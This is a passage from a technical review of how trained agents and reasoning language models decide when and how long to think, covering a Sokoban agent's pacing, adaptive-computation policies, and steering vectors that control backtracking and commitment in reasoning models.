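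Changing the amount of time available gives stronger evidence. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In another test, the researchers held the agent still when it was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution. In those levels, the agent seems to have needed only the extra time. A smaller version of the network, with one layer and one tick per step, also moved in cycles, and thinking steps removed more than 60% of them.

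The researchers also trained new networks that could choose to wait. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward, while waiting subtracted 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. When waiting carried a smaller penalty, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, and the total steps spent waiting and circling stayed about the same or fell slightly. An agent that circled only because it navigated clumsily would have had little reason to replace circling with waiting, so training appears to favour the delay itself.

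Some cycles do look accidental. In one specially built level, the agent could reach a box by two equally good routes. It went right for three steps, came back and went left. When the researchers edited its activations to favour one route from the start, it took that route without turning back. The original detour resembles the wavering that Chan expects between shards of similar strength, although here the competing options were routes to the same goal.

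### The dispute over value

An agent can search through plans by comparing how good their predicted results are. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison in the network and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best.

They based this partly on a value probe. Like many networks trained by reinforcement learning, this one has an extra output that predicts future reward, which the training algorithm uses but the agent does not need when it plays. A probe given activations from the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this output. But the researchers thought the probe was probably counting the squares the agent planned to visit, since a longer solution carries a larger penalty. When they looked at individual squares, they saw no sign of separate values for different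 plans.

They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends whichever partial solution looks most promising. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* examines more positions. The researchers report no correlation between these two counts, although their graph's caption describes a weak one. This result provides little evidence about other kinds of search. A\* examines whole positions, whereas the network builds a separate route for each box and works from both ends.

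In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the path activations to a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state or action. Targets add positive activation to routes and obstacles add negative activation. The strength of the activation determines which route the network keeps. The 2024 study had found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them, but the competition between directions provides evidence of both.

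But the activations do not measure reward accurately. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, yet the activations do not decrease as routes get longer. The network still usually finds the shorter route, because chains grow a few squares at a time and a short chain is complete sooner. To test whether length or completion time determines the choice, the researchers wrote two partial routes directly into the network's memory, with total lengths of 13 and 7, each missing only its last two squares. Both reached the target, and the network chose the longer one, which would have added at least 0.6 to the penalty. When the longer route instead lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

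The experiment used only one level, but its result is consistent with what the kernels do. The activations reflect whether a route seems to work and how strongly the network has built it up. Fixed biases also affect the outcome. In the level with two equally good routes, the network moved down first because its weights favour that direction.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, is more cautious. Its title and abstract no longer mention a value function. The abstract instead describes stored moves, a partial model of how moves change the game, and a form of backtracking, and it calls the algorithm "planning-like". The discussion in the revised text of *Interpreting learned search* still argues that the activations resemble a value function, but lists how they differ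 from one. It also presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how closely a quantity must track reward to count as value. The network compares routes by a number that depends on targets and obstacles but not on the length of the route, even though the reward depends partly on length.

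### The value of thinking about a plan

To decide whether to think more about a plan, a metareasoner needs an estimate of how much further thought would improve its decision. Even a perfect estimate of the plan's value would not provide this. In the earlier example, the planner studied option B although A had the higher expected value.

The path activations do not seem to represent how useful it would be to examine a route further. When two routes compete for a square, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. The network then develops the stronger route and stops developing the weaker one, even if the weaker one is more worth studying. It returns to the weaker route after the stronger one runs into an obstacle and loses activation. This is sensible, but it does not require the network to predict that checking the weaker route would be useful.

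Pacing is a better candidate for metareasoning, since the agent gives up reward for more computation and usually does so when its plan is poor. But a much simpler rule, waiting whenever no route is strong enough, could produce the same behaviour. Reinforcement learning could favour this rule because poor plans in training usually improved with time. A network that followed it would not need to estimate how much its plan would improve or compare that improvement with the penalty for waiting.

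The agent may be following a simple rule that makes it wait whenever it has no usable plan, whether or not more time could produce one. Such a rule would fit Taufeeque and colleagues' report that the agent also cycles once a level has become impossible, continuing until time runs out. This is not exactly a mistake, because the agent can't end the level early and loses 0.1 per step whatever it does. If it has no more boxes to place, walking in circles is as good as anything else.

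The researchers also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. It scored 31.0%, against 12.8% for a baseline that always predicted a cycle, and they concluded that the network probably does not represent whether the agent is in a cycle. The network could estimate the benefit of waiting without representing that the agent is waiting. No published experiment on this network has tested directly for that estimate.

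Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing pairs of positions in which the plan is equally poor. A few more ticks would complete the plan in the first position but would not help in the second, perhaps because the remaining route is too long for the network to build. The network would need to be able to tell the positions apart. An agent that estimates the value of computation should pace more in the first position, while an agent that reacts only to a poor plan should pace equally in both.

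### The five tests applied

The experiments with a waiting action come closest to the cost test, but they don't settle it. Each network trained with only one penalty, so the results show what training favours at that penalty but not whether a trained network would adjust to a new one. The total delay also didn't increase when the penalty for waiting was half the usual size. An ideal planner might have waited longer, but perhaps not by much, since the discount was unchanged. Two waits that delay a bonus 30 steps away would reduce the planner's discounted return by about 0.34 at half the penalty, compared with 0.43 at the usual one.

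Nobody has cleanly tested whether the network thinks more when the reward is larger. Thinking steps helped more in levels with longer solutions, but those levels are harder and offer the same reward for finishing. Raising the bonus would not be enough to test this, because the network receives no information about the size of the reward. Researchers would have to train it with a visible signal, such as a coloured border on levels with a larger bonus, and then show it a signal for an amount it had not seen in training.

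The network partly adapts to changes in its task. Bush and colleagues give examples of it forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear or disappear. Its plans grow from the targets, so moving a target should change which routes it considers. In all these cases, the level changes but the goal stays the same. To test a change of goal, researchers would keep the layout fixed and make one target worthless or harmful. A network that had detected the change should stop developing routes to that target. Neither the published reward nor the network's input allows for such a change.

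The network's learned method also works on some levels larger than those in training, so it is more than a set of memorised layouts. The network's last stage works only for 10 × 10 levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the activations. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of those in training.

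The network fails on large zig-zag levels, even though a person can see the route at once. In these levels, the agent must push boxes from one side to the other through a series of parallel lanes. The network solves them up to 15 × 15 squares but fails at 16 × 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it gets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in larger levels the activations fade as the route grows, because training on small levels never required stronger weights. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4 in a 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

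This failure concerns the network's ability to build plans more than its choice of when to build them. An ideal metareasoner with the same fading activations would also fail, though it might recognise that more time would not help. Taufeeque and colleagues describe another failure that is harder to excuse. In one level, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target, and its repeated lack of progress does not lead it to consider something else.

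The intervention evidence is clearest for plans. Edits to the path channels change the agent's route as predicted, and edits at walls stop the network from abandoning a bad branch. Interventions can therefore control which possibility the network develops. The evidence about the decision to wait is indirect. Extra thinking steps improve the plan and reduce pacing, which suggests that a better plan suppresses pacing. But the extra steps also let time pass, and the network may have learned to pace mainly when its memory is fresh. Researchers could test these explanations by copying a complete plan into the path channels at the first step, without giving the network extra time. If the agent paces because its plan is poor, the pacing should disappear.

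These results fit a learned thinking policy better than explicit metareasoning. The network has general rules for extending, dropping and choosing routes, and it delays acting in situations where waiting has usually helped. These rules respond to the particular level, so they are more flexible than a fixed habit. The unexplained channels could still contain an estimate of the value of waiting, but the known behaviour does not require one.

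### Planning without extra time

A network can also look ahead without any control over how long it thinks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a Sokoban network with no memory and found that it builds a plan in a single pass through its layers. It computes the plan from scratch at every step, so it can't gain anything by pacing. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero considers moves a few turns ahead. Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate whether it can plan more generally. The chess network also performs a fixed amount of computation for each position it evaluates, so it can't think longer about a difficult one.

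## Policies trained to decide when to think

The published Sokoban network gains thinking time only by making unnecessary moves. Other researchers have used reward to train agents to choose explicitly between thinking and acting. Most of these agents control only when or how long they think, but a few also control what they think about.

The idea dates from around 2016, when Graves introduced adaptive computation time, which adds a unit to a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) to signal when it should stop. Training balances success at the task against a "ponder cost" for extra steps. In 2017, Hamrick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a metacontroller, which chooses which of several internal models to consult and how many times. In 2023, Chung and colleagues introduced Thinker, which learns which branches of a search tree to explore but not how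 long to search.

### Adaptive Internal Computation

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) describes a design called Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC). The network first turns its observation into a list of 256 numbers. A small group of layers then refines this list up to eight times, using the same weights each time, while the environment is paused. After each refinement, three output components, called heads, take the list as input. The action head gives the probability of each outward action, the value head predicts future reward, and the halting head gives the probability of stopping. When the network stops, which it must do after the eighth refinement, it acts on the action head's latest output.

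Let *h*ₖ be the probability that the network stops after refinement *k*, given that it has got that far. The probability that *d* is the last refinement is

*q*(*d*) = (1 − *h*₁) × … × (1 − *h*₍d−1₎) × *h*d,

with *h*d equal to 1 at the limit. If π*d*(*a*) is the probability that the action head gives to action *a* after *d* refinements, the joint probability of stopping there and taking that action is

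*p*(*a*, *d*) = *q*(*d*) × π*d*(*a*).

Suppose the limit is four refinements and the first three stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The network stops after one refinement with probability 0.2, after two with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, after three with probability 0.08, and after four with probability 0.24. If the action head gives some action a probability of 0.7 after two refinements, the joint probability of stopping after two refinements and taking that action is 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336.

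Training treats the number of refinements and the action as a single decision. If refining twice and then taking an action brings more reward than expected, the algorithm makes the network more likely to continue after the first refinement, stop after the second, and take that action. Nobody has to specify how much thinking each situation requires.

The training objective also includes a penalty for thinking,

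λ × (average number of refinements) / (maximum number).

In the example, the average is 2.36 out of 4, so if λ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.0059. With the limit of eight in the main experiments, each expected refinement adds 0.00125. The penalty covers only the current decision, so it doesn't increase when an action may lead to a situation that needs a lot of thought.

### Why the amount of thinking should vary

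Even when every refinement carries the same penalty, some situations warrant more refinements than others. Salla and Stepputtis give an example with four equally likely situations. In three of them, the network finds an action worth 1 after a single refinement. In the fourth, the action it finds after *d* refinements is worth *d*/4, so it needs four refinements to find an action worth 1.

An ideal allocator uses one refinement in each of the three easy situations and four in the hard one. It averages 1.75 refinements and always scores 1. A schedule that ignores the situation, using one refinement a quarter of the time and two otherwise, also averages 1.75 refinements. But its average score in the hard situation is only 1.75/4 = 0.4375, which brings its overall average score to (3 + 0.4375)/4 = 0.859.

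The general theorem says how large this loss must be. Suppose a fraction ε of situations are hard and need *K* refinements, and stopping after *d* of them loses at least Δ(1 − *d*/*K*). The ideal allocator averages *b* = 1 + ε(*K* − 1) refinements and loses nothing. Any schedule that ignores the situation and uses no more thinking on average loses at least

εΔ(1 − *b*/*K*).

In the example, ε is 1/4, *K* is 4 and Δ is 1, which gives a loss of 0.141, exactly the difference between 1 and 0.859.

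The theorem shows what can be gained by varying the amount of thinking, but it assumes that the allocator knows which situations are hard. A network has to learn to recognise them from what it can observe before it stops thinking.

### Results on twelve tasks

Salla and Stepputtis tested AIC on tasks that included stacking cubes with a robot arm, steering a simulated ant through a maze, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. AIC averaged 3.3 refinements per decision, ranging from 1.0 on a grid task that every method solved perfectly to 5.6 on a puzzle. On four control and robotics tasks, AIC made decisions 31% to 44% faster than a network that always used eight refinements.

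The gains in reward were modest. Compared with the best network that used a fixed number of refinements, AIC earned more on seven tasks, the same on one and less on four. Three of the seven gains and three of the four losses were statistically significant. When picking up a cube, for example, AIC scored 0.493 and a network that always used four refinements scored 0.491. In a grid world with four rooms, AIC scored 0.951 and the best fixed network scored 0.973. Salla and Stepputtis tried twenty combinations of training settings on the grid world task, and AIC did worse in all of them than a fixed network with the same average amount of thinking.

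To see how much better the stopping could be, they let a privileged allocator control the same trained network. It chose the number of refinements using information from the simulator, such as whether the gripper was touching the cube. On the cube-picking task it scored 0.676, compared with 0.493 for AIC and 0.474 for the fixed network tuned for an eight-refinement limit, so AIC closed 9% of the gap between the fixed network and the privileged allocator. Across the nine tasks where AIC beat that kind of fixed network, it closed between 1% and 18% of the gap, and the 18% came mostly from training the value heads. The privileged allocator could use more refinements than AIC, so some of its advantage may come from extra thinking.

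In a separate test on four tasks, an allocator given the actual benefit of further refinement, which no agent could know in advance, closed 30% of the gap. Encouraging the halting head to vary its decisions more during training closed at most 7.4% of it. The halting head seems to detect only a small part of what makes thinking worthwhile.

AIC does detect something about when more thinking helps, though. Salla and Stepputtis forced the network to act after one refinement on roughly the quarter of decisions where it had thought longest. On those nine tasks, the average reward fell by 0.089, compared with 0.043 when they cut short the same number of randomly chosen decisions. Most of the difference arose because cutting short a long deliberation removes more refinements. When they matched the number of refinements removed, the difference shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. A clear difference remained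 on seven of the twelve tasks.

In other experiments, the gains could come from better allocation of thinking or just from more thinking. Adding adaptive stopping raised the score on the cube-picking task by about 0.05, but it also raised the number of refinements per decision from one to about three and a half. A fairer comparison would use a fixed schedule with the same average number of refinements, or shuffle AIC's stopping points among situations while keeping the total number of refinements constant.

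### Stopping without an estimate of what thinking is worth

AIC's halting head takes the refined list directly as input and does not use the value heads' reward predictions. The network therefore does not use those predictions to estimate the value of computation (VOC) when deciding whether to stop, although a rise in predicted reward from one refinement to the next would suggest that the last refinement helped. Salla and Stepputtis prove that replacing every value prediction in a trained network with an arbitrary number would not change when the network stops or which actions it takes. The value heads affect behaviour only through training, because learning to predict reward changes the list that all three heads share.

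The predictions would also be a poor guide. In each situation, all the value heads learn to predict the same result, the reward that followed the amount of thinking the network chose. Suppose acting after one refinement earns 0, acting after two earns 1, and the network chooses each half the time. Both heads learn to predict 0.5, so the difference between them is 0, although the second refinement is worth 1. When Salla and Stepputtis replaced the halting head with a rule that stopped once the predictions no longer rose enough, the score on the cube-picking task fell from 0.493 to 0.443.

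AIC therefore fits the description of a learned thinking policy. The training algorithm compares the results of longer and shorter deliberation, and the halting head learns a tendency to stop in certain conditions. The proof doesn't rule out that the refined list contains an estimate of how much more thinking would help. Training might have produced such an estimate if it was useful, but nobody has looked for one.

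A halting head trained on a simpler signal can score about as well. Salla and Stepputtis trained another head, without any information about reward, only to predict whether the next refinement would leave the action probabilities almost unchanged. It scored within 0.0001 of AIC on the main ant maze and did about as well as AIC on most of the other tasks in that comparison, but it averaged 4.2 refinements across all twelve tasks, compared with 3.3 for AIC. This prediction covers only part of the VOC, because it leaves out whether the new action would be better.

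They also compared AIC with POGP, an earlier method of theirs. Both methods controlled a diffusion policy, a network that constructs an action by removing noise in steps. Unlike AIC, POGP uses predictions of value to decide when to stop. It stops when the predicted gains from successive steps become small, much like Russell and Wefald's one-step rule. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the two methods earned similar rewards, but AIC used 22% to 28% fewer steps. On these tasks, at least, estimating value at each step gave no advantage over a trained habit of stopping.

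### Reacting, planning and the clock

Other designs put the choice at a different point. Labiosa and Hanna trained a policy to choose between a fast controller and a planner. Muppidi and colleagues use a policy, which they call a gate, to set how long a search runs. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang modified Thinker so that it could end its own search.

| Design | What the policy observes | How thinking is priced | What it chooses |
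|---|---|---|---|
| Salla and Stepputtis | The refined list after each step | Fixed penalty per refinement | When to stop |
| Labiosa and Hanna | The fast controller's uncertainty, distance to the goal, its own last choice, recent history | Time in proportion to the plan's length | Whether to plan, and how far ahead |
| Muppidi and colleagues | The game, the planner's features and its estimate of the position's value, any clock | Game time that passes during the search | How long to search |
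| Wang | A summary of the search so far | Fixed penalty per step | Which branch to explore, and when to stop |

In Labiosa and Hanna's tasks, every action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan of *k* steps takes 0.5*k* units. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, compared with 10 for ten reactive moves. The fast controller consists of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. When their outputs differ or have low confidence, the controller is probably in a situation it wasn't trained for.

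The trained policy reached the goal sooner than any fixed strategy in all five environments. In a simplified version of Sokoban, it used 24.3 units on average, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy, which was to always make medium-length plans. With a robot arm, it used 12.2 units compared with 30.0, and 77% of its choices were to react. The uncertainty score mattered in both environments. In the Sokoban task, the total rose to 73.9 without the uncertainty score and to 110.7 without the history of recent observations, perhaps because without that history the policy could no longer tell whether the controller was making progress.

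Uncertainty is a sign that planning may help, but it can also be high when planning would gain nothing. In tasks with a few discrete moves, the uncertainty score is high whenever the controller spreads its probability over several moves. Two equally good routes around an obstacle could therefore produce a high score, and a policy that relied on the score would plan unnecessarily.

Muppidi and colleagues don't separately penalize their gate for thinking, because the game already does. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the planner runs 32 simulations per frame, and the gate chooses a search of one to four frames. The average number of simulations per frame is the same whatever the gate chooses, so it is choosing between many shallow searches and fewer deep ones, whose results arrive later.

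The gate outscored the best fixed search length in Pac-Man (2,370 to 2,149), Tetris (45.6 to 27.6) and Snake (16.5 to 14.9). In Tetris, it acted immediately on nearly empty boards and usually searched for two or four frames on crowded ones. In Pac-Man, it searched longest when the nearest ghost was far away. Mistakes matter most when a ghost is close, but so does delay, so thinking less can be a sensible response to danger.

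Both the gate and Labiosa and Hanna's policy fix the length of planning before it starts, so they can't stop early if the first result makes the rest pointless. In the earlier example with *x* and *y*, committing to both checks in advance would reduce the planner's net gain from 0.10 to 0.05. AIC and Dynamic Thinker can both respond to intermediate results.

### Choosing which branch to explore

Dynamic Thinker comes closest to choosing what to think about. Its network moves through a search tree, and at each step it can follow a branch to a new position, return to the start of the tree, or end the search and act. Its input summarizes the current position and the starting position, including each one's estimated value, how often the network has visited it, and the average and highest values found beyond it. Reinforcement learning trains all of these choices together, with a penalty for each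 step.

Wang tested Dynamic Thinker on the knapsack problem, in which the agent must choose from nine items with different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. The agent adds one item at a time, and a perfect solution earns 1. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, Dynamic Thinker scored 0.954 after the penalty and averaged 3.4 search steps per move. The best version of Thinker with a fixed search length took nine steps and scored 0.932.

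In two other versions of the problem, a perfect solution earned a bonus of 1 or 2. At the same penalty, agents trained on these versions averaged 7.2 and 14.0 steps. The timing of the search also changed. Without a bonus, an agent trained with a penalty of 0.0005 did no search before choosing the first item and searched more as it went on. With the larger bonus and a penalty of 0.0015, the agent often used the maximum of 20 steps before its first choice, when one wrong item could rule out the perfect solution. The exact lengths are unreliable, since the average with the larger bonus was lower, at 9.8 steps, when the penalty was half as large. But the general pattern fits a rational thinker, who would search more and earlier when more depends on getting the answer exactly right.

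Training didn't always find a good policy. With the larger bonus and no penalty, Dynamic Thinker scored 2.67, while a fixed search of 19 steps scored 2.77. Dynamic Thinker could have matched that score by always searching for 19 steps, so it fell short because it failed to learn a better policy. With the smaller bonus and a penalty of 0.008, it cut its search to 3.8 steps and scored 1.21, while a fixed search of nine steps scored 1.60. A high penalty may have discouraged search before the network had learned to use it well.

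The network observes much of what it would need to estimate the VOC, including how good the best branch looks and how thoroughly it has explored each position. It could instead have learned simpler rules, such as returning to the start when a branch looks poor and stopping when it finds a nearly full knapsack. Wang studied only the network's behaviour. The test based on Hay and colleagues' counterexample, in which researchers raise the value of a known option, could help to show whether the network estimates the VOC or follows simpler rules.

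### An agent that imagines routes

Wang notes that letting a fast network control a slower search is also biologically plausible, and cites the agent in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024). The agent is a recurrent network that navigates mazes. At each step it can either move or imagine a sequence of moves, called a rollout, whose result becomes an input to the network. Rollouts take time that the agent could have spent collecting reward, so training favours them only where they improve later moves enough to make up for the lost time.

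The agent learned to plan when planning was useful, and its use of rollouts helped explain why people think longer at some points in such a task than at others. The rollouts also resembled the hippocampal replay that Mattar and Daw had explained by gain and need. A network trained on reward triggers the agent's rollouts, and the agent is not designed to calculate gain or need.

The agent chooses when to imagine but has little direct control over what it imagines, because it draws each rollout from its own policy. It therefore tends to imagine moves it was already inclined to make, which resembles the "habit of thought" that Morris and colleagues proposed. The resemblance to human thinking times and to replay doesn't show whether the network estimates the benefit of a rollout, because a network that had learned to imagine routes when it was far from the goal could produce much the same pattern.

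### Changing the price or the task after training

AIC, Dynamic Thinker, and Labiosa and Hanna's policy don't receive the penalty for thinking as an input, so they couldn't detect it if an engineer raised the penalty after training. In Salla and Stepputtis's example, each refinement in the hard situation adds 1/4 to the value of the action. The optimal number of refinements there is four if the penalty for each is below 1/4, and one if it is higher. A trained AIC network would keep using the number of refinements it had learned, even if the penalty changed.

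Retraining with a different penalty does change how much these policies compute. On the sentence task, AIC averaged 3.1 refinements when trained with λ at 0.01, and a separate network trained with λ at 0.003 averaged 4.1. In the standard knapsack problem, newly trained versions of Dynamic Thinker went from 7.9 search steps per move to 3.0 as the penalty rose from 0.0001 to 0.002. These results show that training fits a policy to a penalty, but they provide little evidence about whether the running policy weighs that penalty against anything.

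Labiosa and Hanna found a similar trend when they trained new policies with different planning penalties. The policies planned less often as the penalty rose, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. They concluded that their method learns when to plan but not how long to plan. The evidence for the second part is weak, because the penalty is proportional to a plan's length. Two short plans carry the same penalty as one plan twice as long, so a higher penalty doesn't necessarily favour shorter plans.

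Muppidi and colleagues have the best evidence that a trained policy can adjust while running. In their timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the gate receives the remaining time as an input. The same network mostly chose the shortest search with 300 ticks on the clock, but chose deep searches much more often with 4,100. Its expected score, averaged over five clock settings, was also higher than that of the best fixed or hand-designed schedule, at 0.58 against 0.46 in Hex and 0.59 against 0.51 in Go.

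This passes the cost test in the same form that human chess players do. But the gate had trained with many different clock settings, so it could have learned which search lengths go with which amounts of time. A harder test would keep the clock settings the same but make each simulation use two ticks instead of one. The gate has a memory, so it could detect that the clock was running down too fast. If it estimated the value of each search, it should then start saving time for the positions where search helps most.

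Muppidi and colleagues also ran their trained Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake agents with the game on one processor and the planner on another. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation without retraining. They had designed the simulation to match the delays in this setup, so the result shows that the simulation was accurate, not that the gate can adapt to different delays.

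In one experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the fast controller keep learning from the planner's moves. As the controller improved and its uncertainty fell, the policy planned less, and it eventually stopped planning in all three environments they tested. The policy was also still learning, so the change could have come from its further training. Freezing the policy and giving it a better controller could settle this. The policy receives the uncertainty score at every decision, so it might well adapt immediately.

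A halting head has no such outside signal. Salla and Stepputtis warn that it may stop too early in rare situations that training covered poorly. On one of their tasks, stacking cubes with occasional slips, AIC averaged only 1.9 refinements, and in a separate comparison adaptive stopping changed the reward by just 0.002. More thinking may not help with slips, since the best fixed network used a single refinement and scored higher than AIC.

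None of these experiments changed the agent's goal after training. Dynamic Thinker would be a good candidate for such a test, because it chooses both which branches to explore and when to stop. Researchers could give it the bonus and the penalty as input, train it on a range of values for each, and then test it on combinations outside those ranges. If a higher bonus only made it search longer, it might be following a learned rule about duration. If it were estimating what each thought is worth, it should also change which branches it explores.

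## What selects the next step inside a reasoning model

A reasoning language model writes one token at a time, and the process that picks ordinary words also determines whether it checks a result, starts again or finishes. It has no halting head or gate. When a model writes "Wait" or "But" after proposing an answer, it typically goes back over its work, which researchers call backtracking. It commits to the answer by writing the marker that ends its reasoning trace.

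The network computes the probability of each possible next token from its activations. Whatever selects the next line of thought must therefore affect the activations before the word that marks the change appears, and researchers can look for it in those activations.

### Steering vectors and the moment before "wait"

A steering vector is a direction in a network's activations that researchers add or subtract to make some behaviour more or less likely. The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages,

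*u* = mean activation where the behaviour occurs − mean activation in a comparison set,

and then replaces each activation *h* with *h* + α*u* while the model writes. A positive α should promote the behaviour and a negative α should suppress it. The edits that Mini and colleagues used to redirect the maze-solving mouse were steering vectors.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. On 100 tasks, five distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models, and used a larger share of them to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples. The researchers built a vector for each of these behaviours and tested the vectors on three distilled models with 50 new tasks.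 Adding a vector increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. The vectors for most behaviours pointed in distinct directions, so the models don't rely on one general setting for "think harder".

These vectors average over the words of a backtracking sentence as well as the token before it, so they may partly capture the wording of such sentences. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked only at the token before "wait". They trained a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of an 8-billion-parameter distilled model into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" and examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

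Strengthening the features that make "wait" more likely often just made the model repeat the word. Strengthening those that make it less likely had more varied effects. On a problem that asks for three primes adding up to 100, one feature returned the model to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" over and over. A third made it conclude, and reversing that feature made it try again. Several possible next steps seem to compete with "wait", and a feature can make "wait" less likely by making any of them more likely.

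Steering a reasoning model to write "wait" less often can make its responses longer. Troitskii and colleagues steered four features on 100 mathematics problems, during the first 100 tokens only. Three of the features lower the probability of "wait", and strengthening them lengthened the typical response by 21% to 39%, with accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering. Strengthening the fourth, which raises the probability of "wait", lengthened responses by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%, perhaps because steering this strong disrupted the reasoning.

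### What reasoning training adds

If activations control when a model checks or backtracks, training could have taught the model these skills or only when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and a thinking model made from it by further training.

The researchers sorted the sentences in the thinking model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using patterns in that model's activations. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards what the thinking model would write. The base model then solved problems with the thinking model running alongside. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to choose the kind of step, then steered the base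 model with the matching vector.

In four pairs where the thinking model was trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the thinking model while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. In five pairs where training had included imitating another model's reasoning, the hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap. The table compares two pairs of 32-billion-parameter models on school mathematics and on harder competition problems.

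| How the thinking model learned | Problems | Base model | Hybrid | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Competition | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Imitation | School | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | Competition | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

The hybrid's performance depended on both the kind of step chosen and the timing of the steering. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap, but only 20% to 28% when the researchers chose the kind of step at random. Steering at random moments closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model.

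Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation also changes the skills. This agrees with the evidence in an earlier section that reinforcement learning amplifies what the starting policy can do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), also cites work by Ward and colleagues that found directions for backtracking in base models. The conclusion is less secure for hard problems, where the hybrid closed only about half the gap for the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could mean their method failed to find good vectors.

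At every disagreement, the hybrid still relies on the thinking model to determine when a step is due, so it does not show how the thinking model does this.

### One answer, proposed many times

Confidence is a candidate for the missing signal, since low confidence in an answer is a reason to check it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens just after a model proposes an answer. They counted a sentence as an answer proposal if it reaches an answer and the model could plausibly stop soon afterwards. This includes "Therefore, I think the answer is X" but not "Maybe the answer is X".

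The researchers collected about 9,400 attempts by three models with 32 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The models made about eight proposals per attempt across all attempts, but about 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer. Those attempts averaged 4.7 to 8.6 proposals, depending on the model. So the models usually went on reasoning after their first proposal and came back to the same answer several times. This alone doesn't show that the checks were a mistake, just as it didn't for the chess players who only confirmed their first choice.

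To find a confidence signal, Cheng and colleagues interrupted each attempt after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Then they split the proposals at the median and subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence. The resulting directions were similar for all five sets of questions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (1 would mean identical directions).

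The researchers built this direction from confidence ratings, but it also controlled backtracking. When they added it at the last token of a proposal, the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar fell by 0.22 to 0.34. Subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. A second direction, which they built to separate final proposals from earlier ones, was about as effective.

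Switching from subtracting to adding the commitment direction moved the models' confidence ratings by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The two directions are nearly unrelated numerically. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promotes "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction promotes the start of the marker that ends reasoning at one end, and words such as "However" at the other. The confidence direction also has its strongest effect in earlier layers than the commitment direction does. One possible reading is that the network first assesses its answer and later layers turn that assessment into a tendency to continue or stop.

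In a longer test, Cheng and colleagues started from a proposal in the middle of the model's reasoning and kept steering as it continued. Steering toward more confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer further proposals, with little loss of accuracy. The response grew by 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals when they steered toward less confidence. In one example, Olmo 3 proposed 107 as the answer to a competition problem and immediately began expressing doubt about it. When steered toward more confidence, it proposed 107 again and finished.

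The timing of the added confidence also mattered. When the researchers applied weak steering toward confidence from the first token, responses became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo 3's accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers suggest that early confidence discourages backtracking at the steps where backtracking is most useful.

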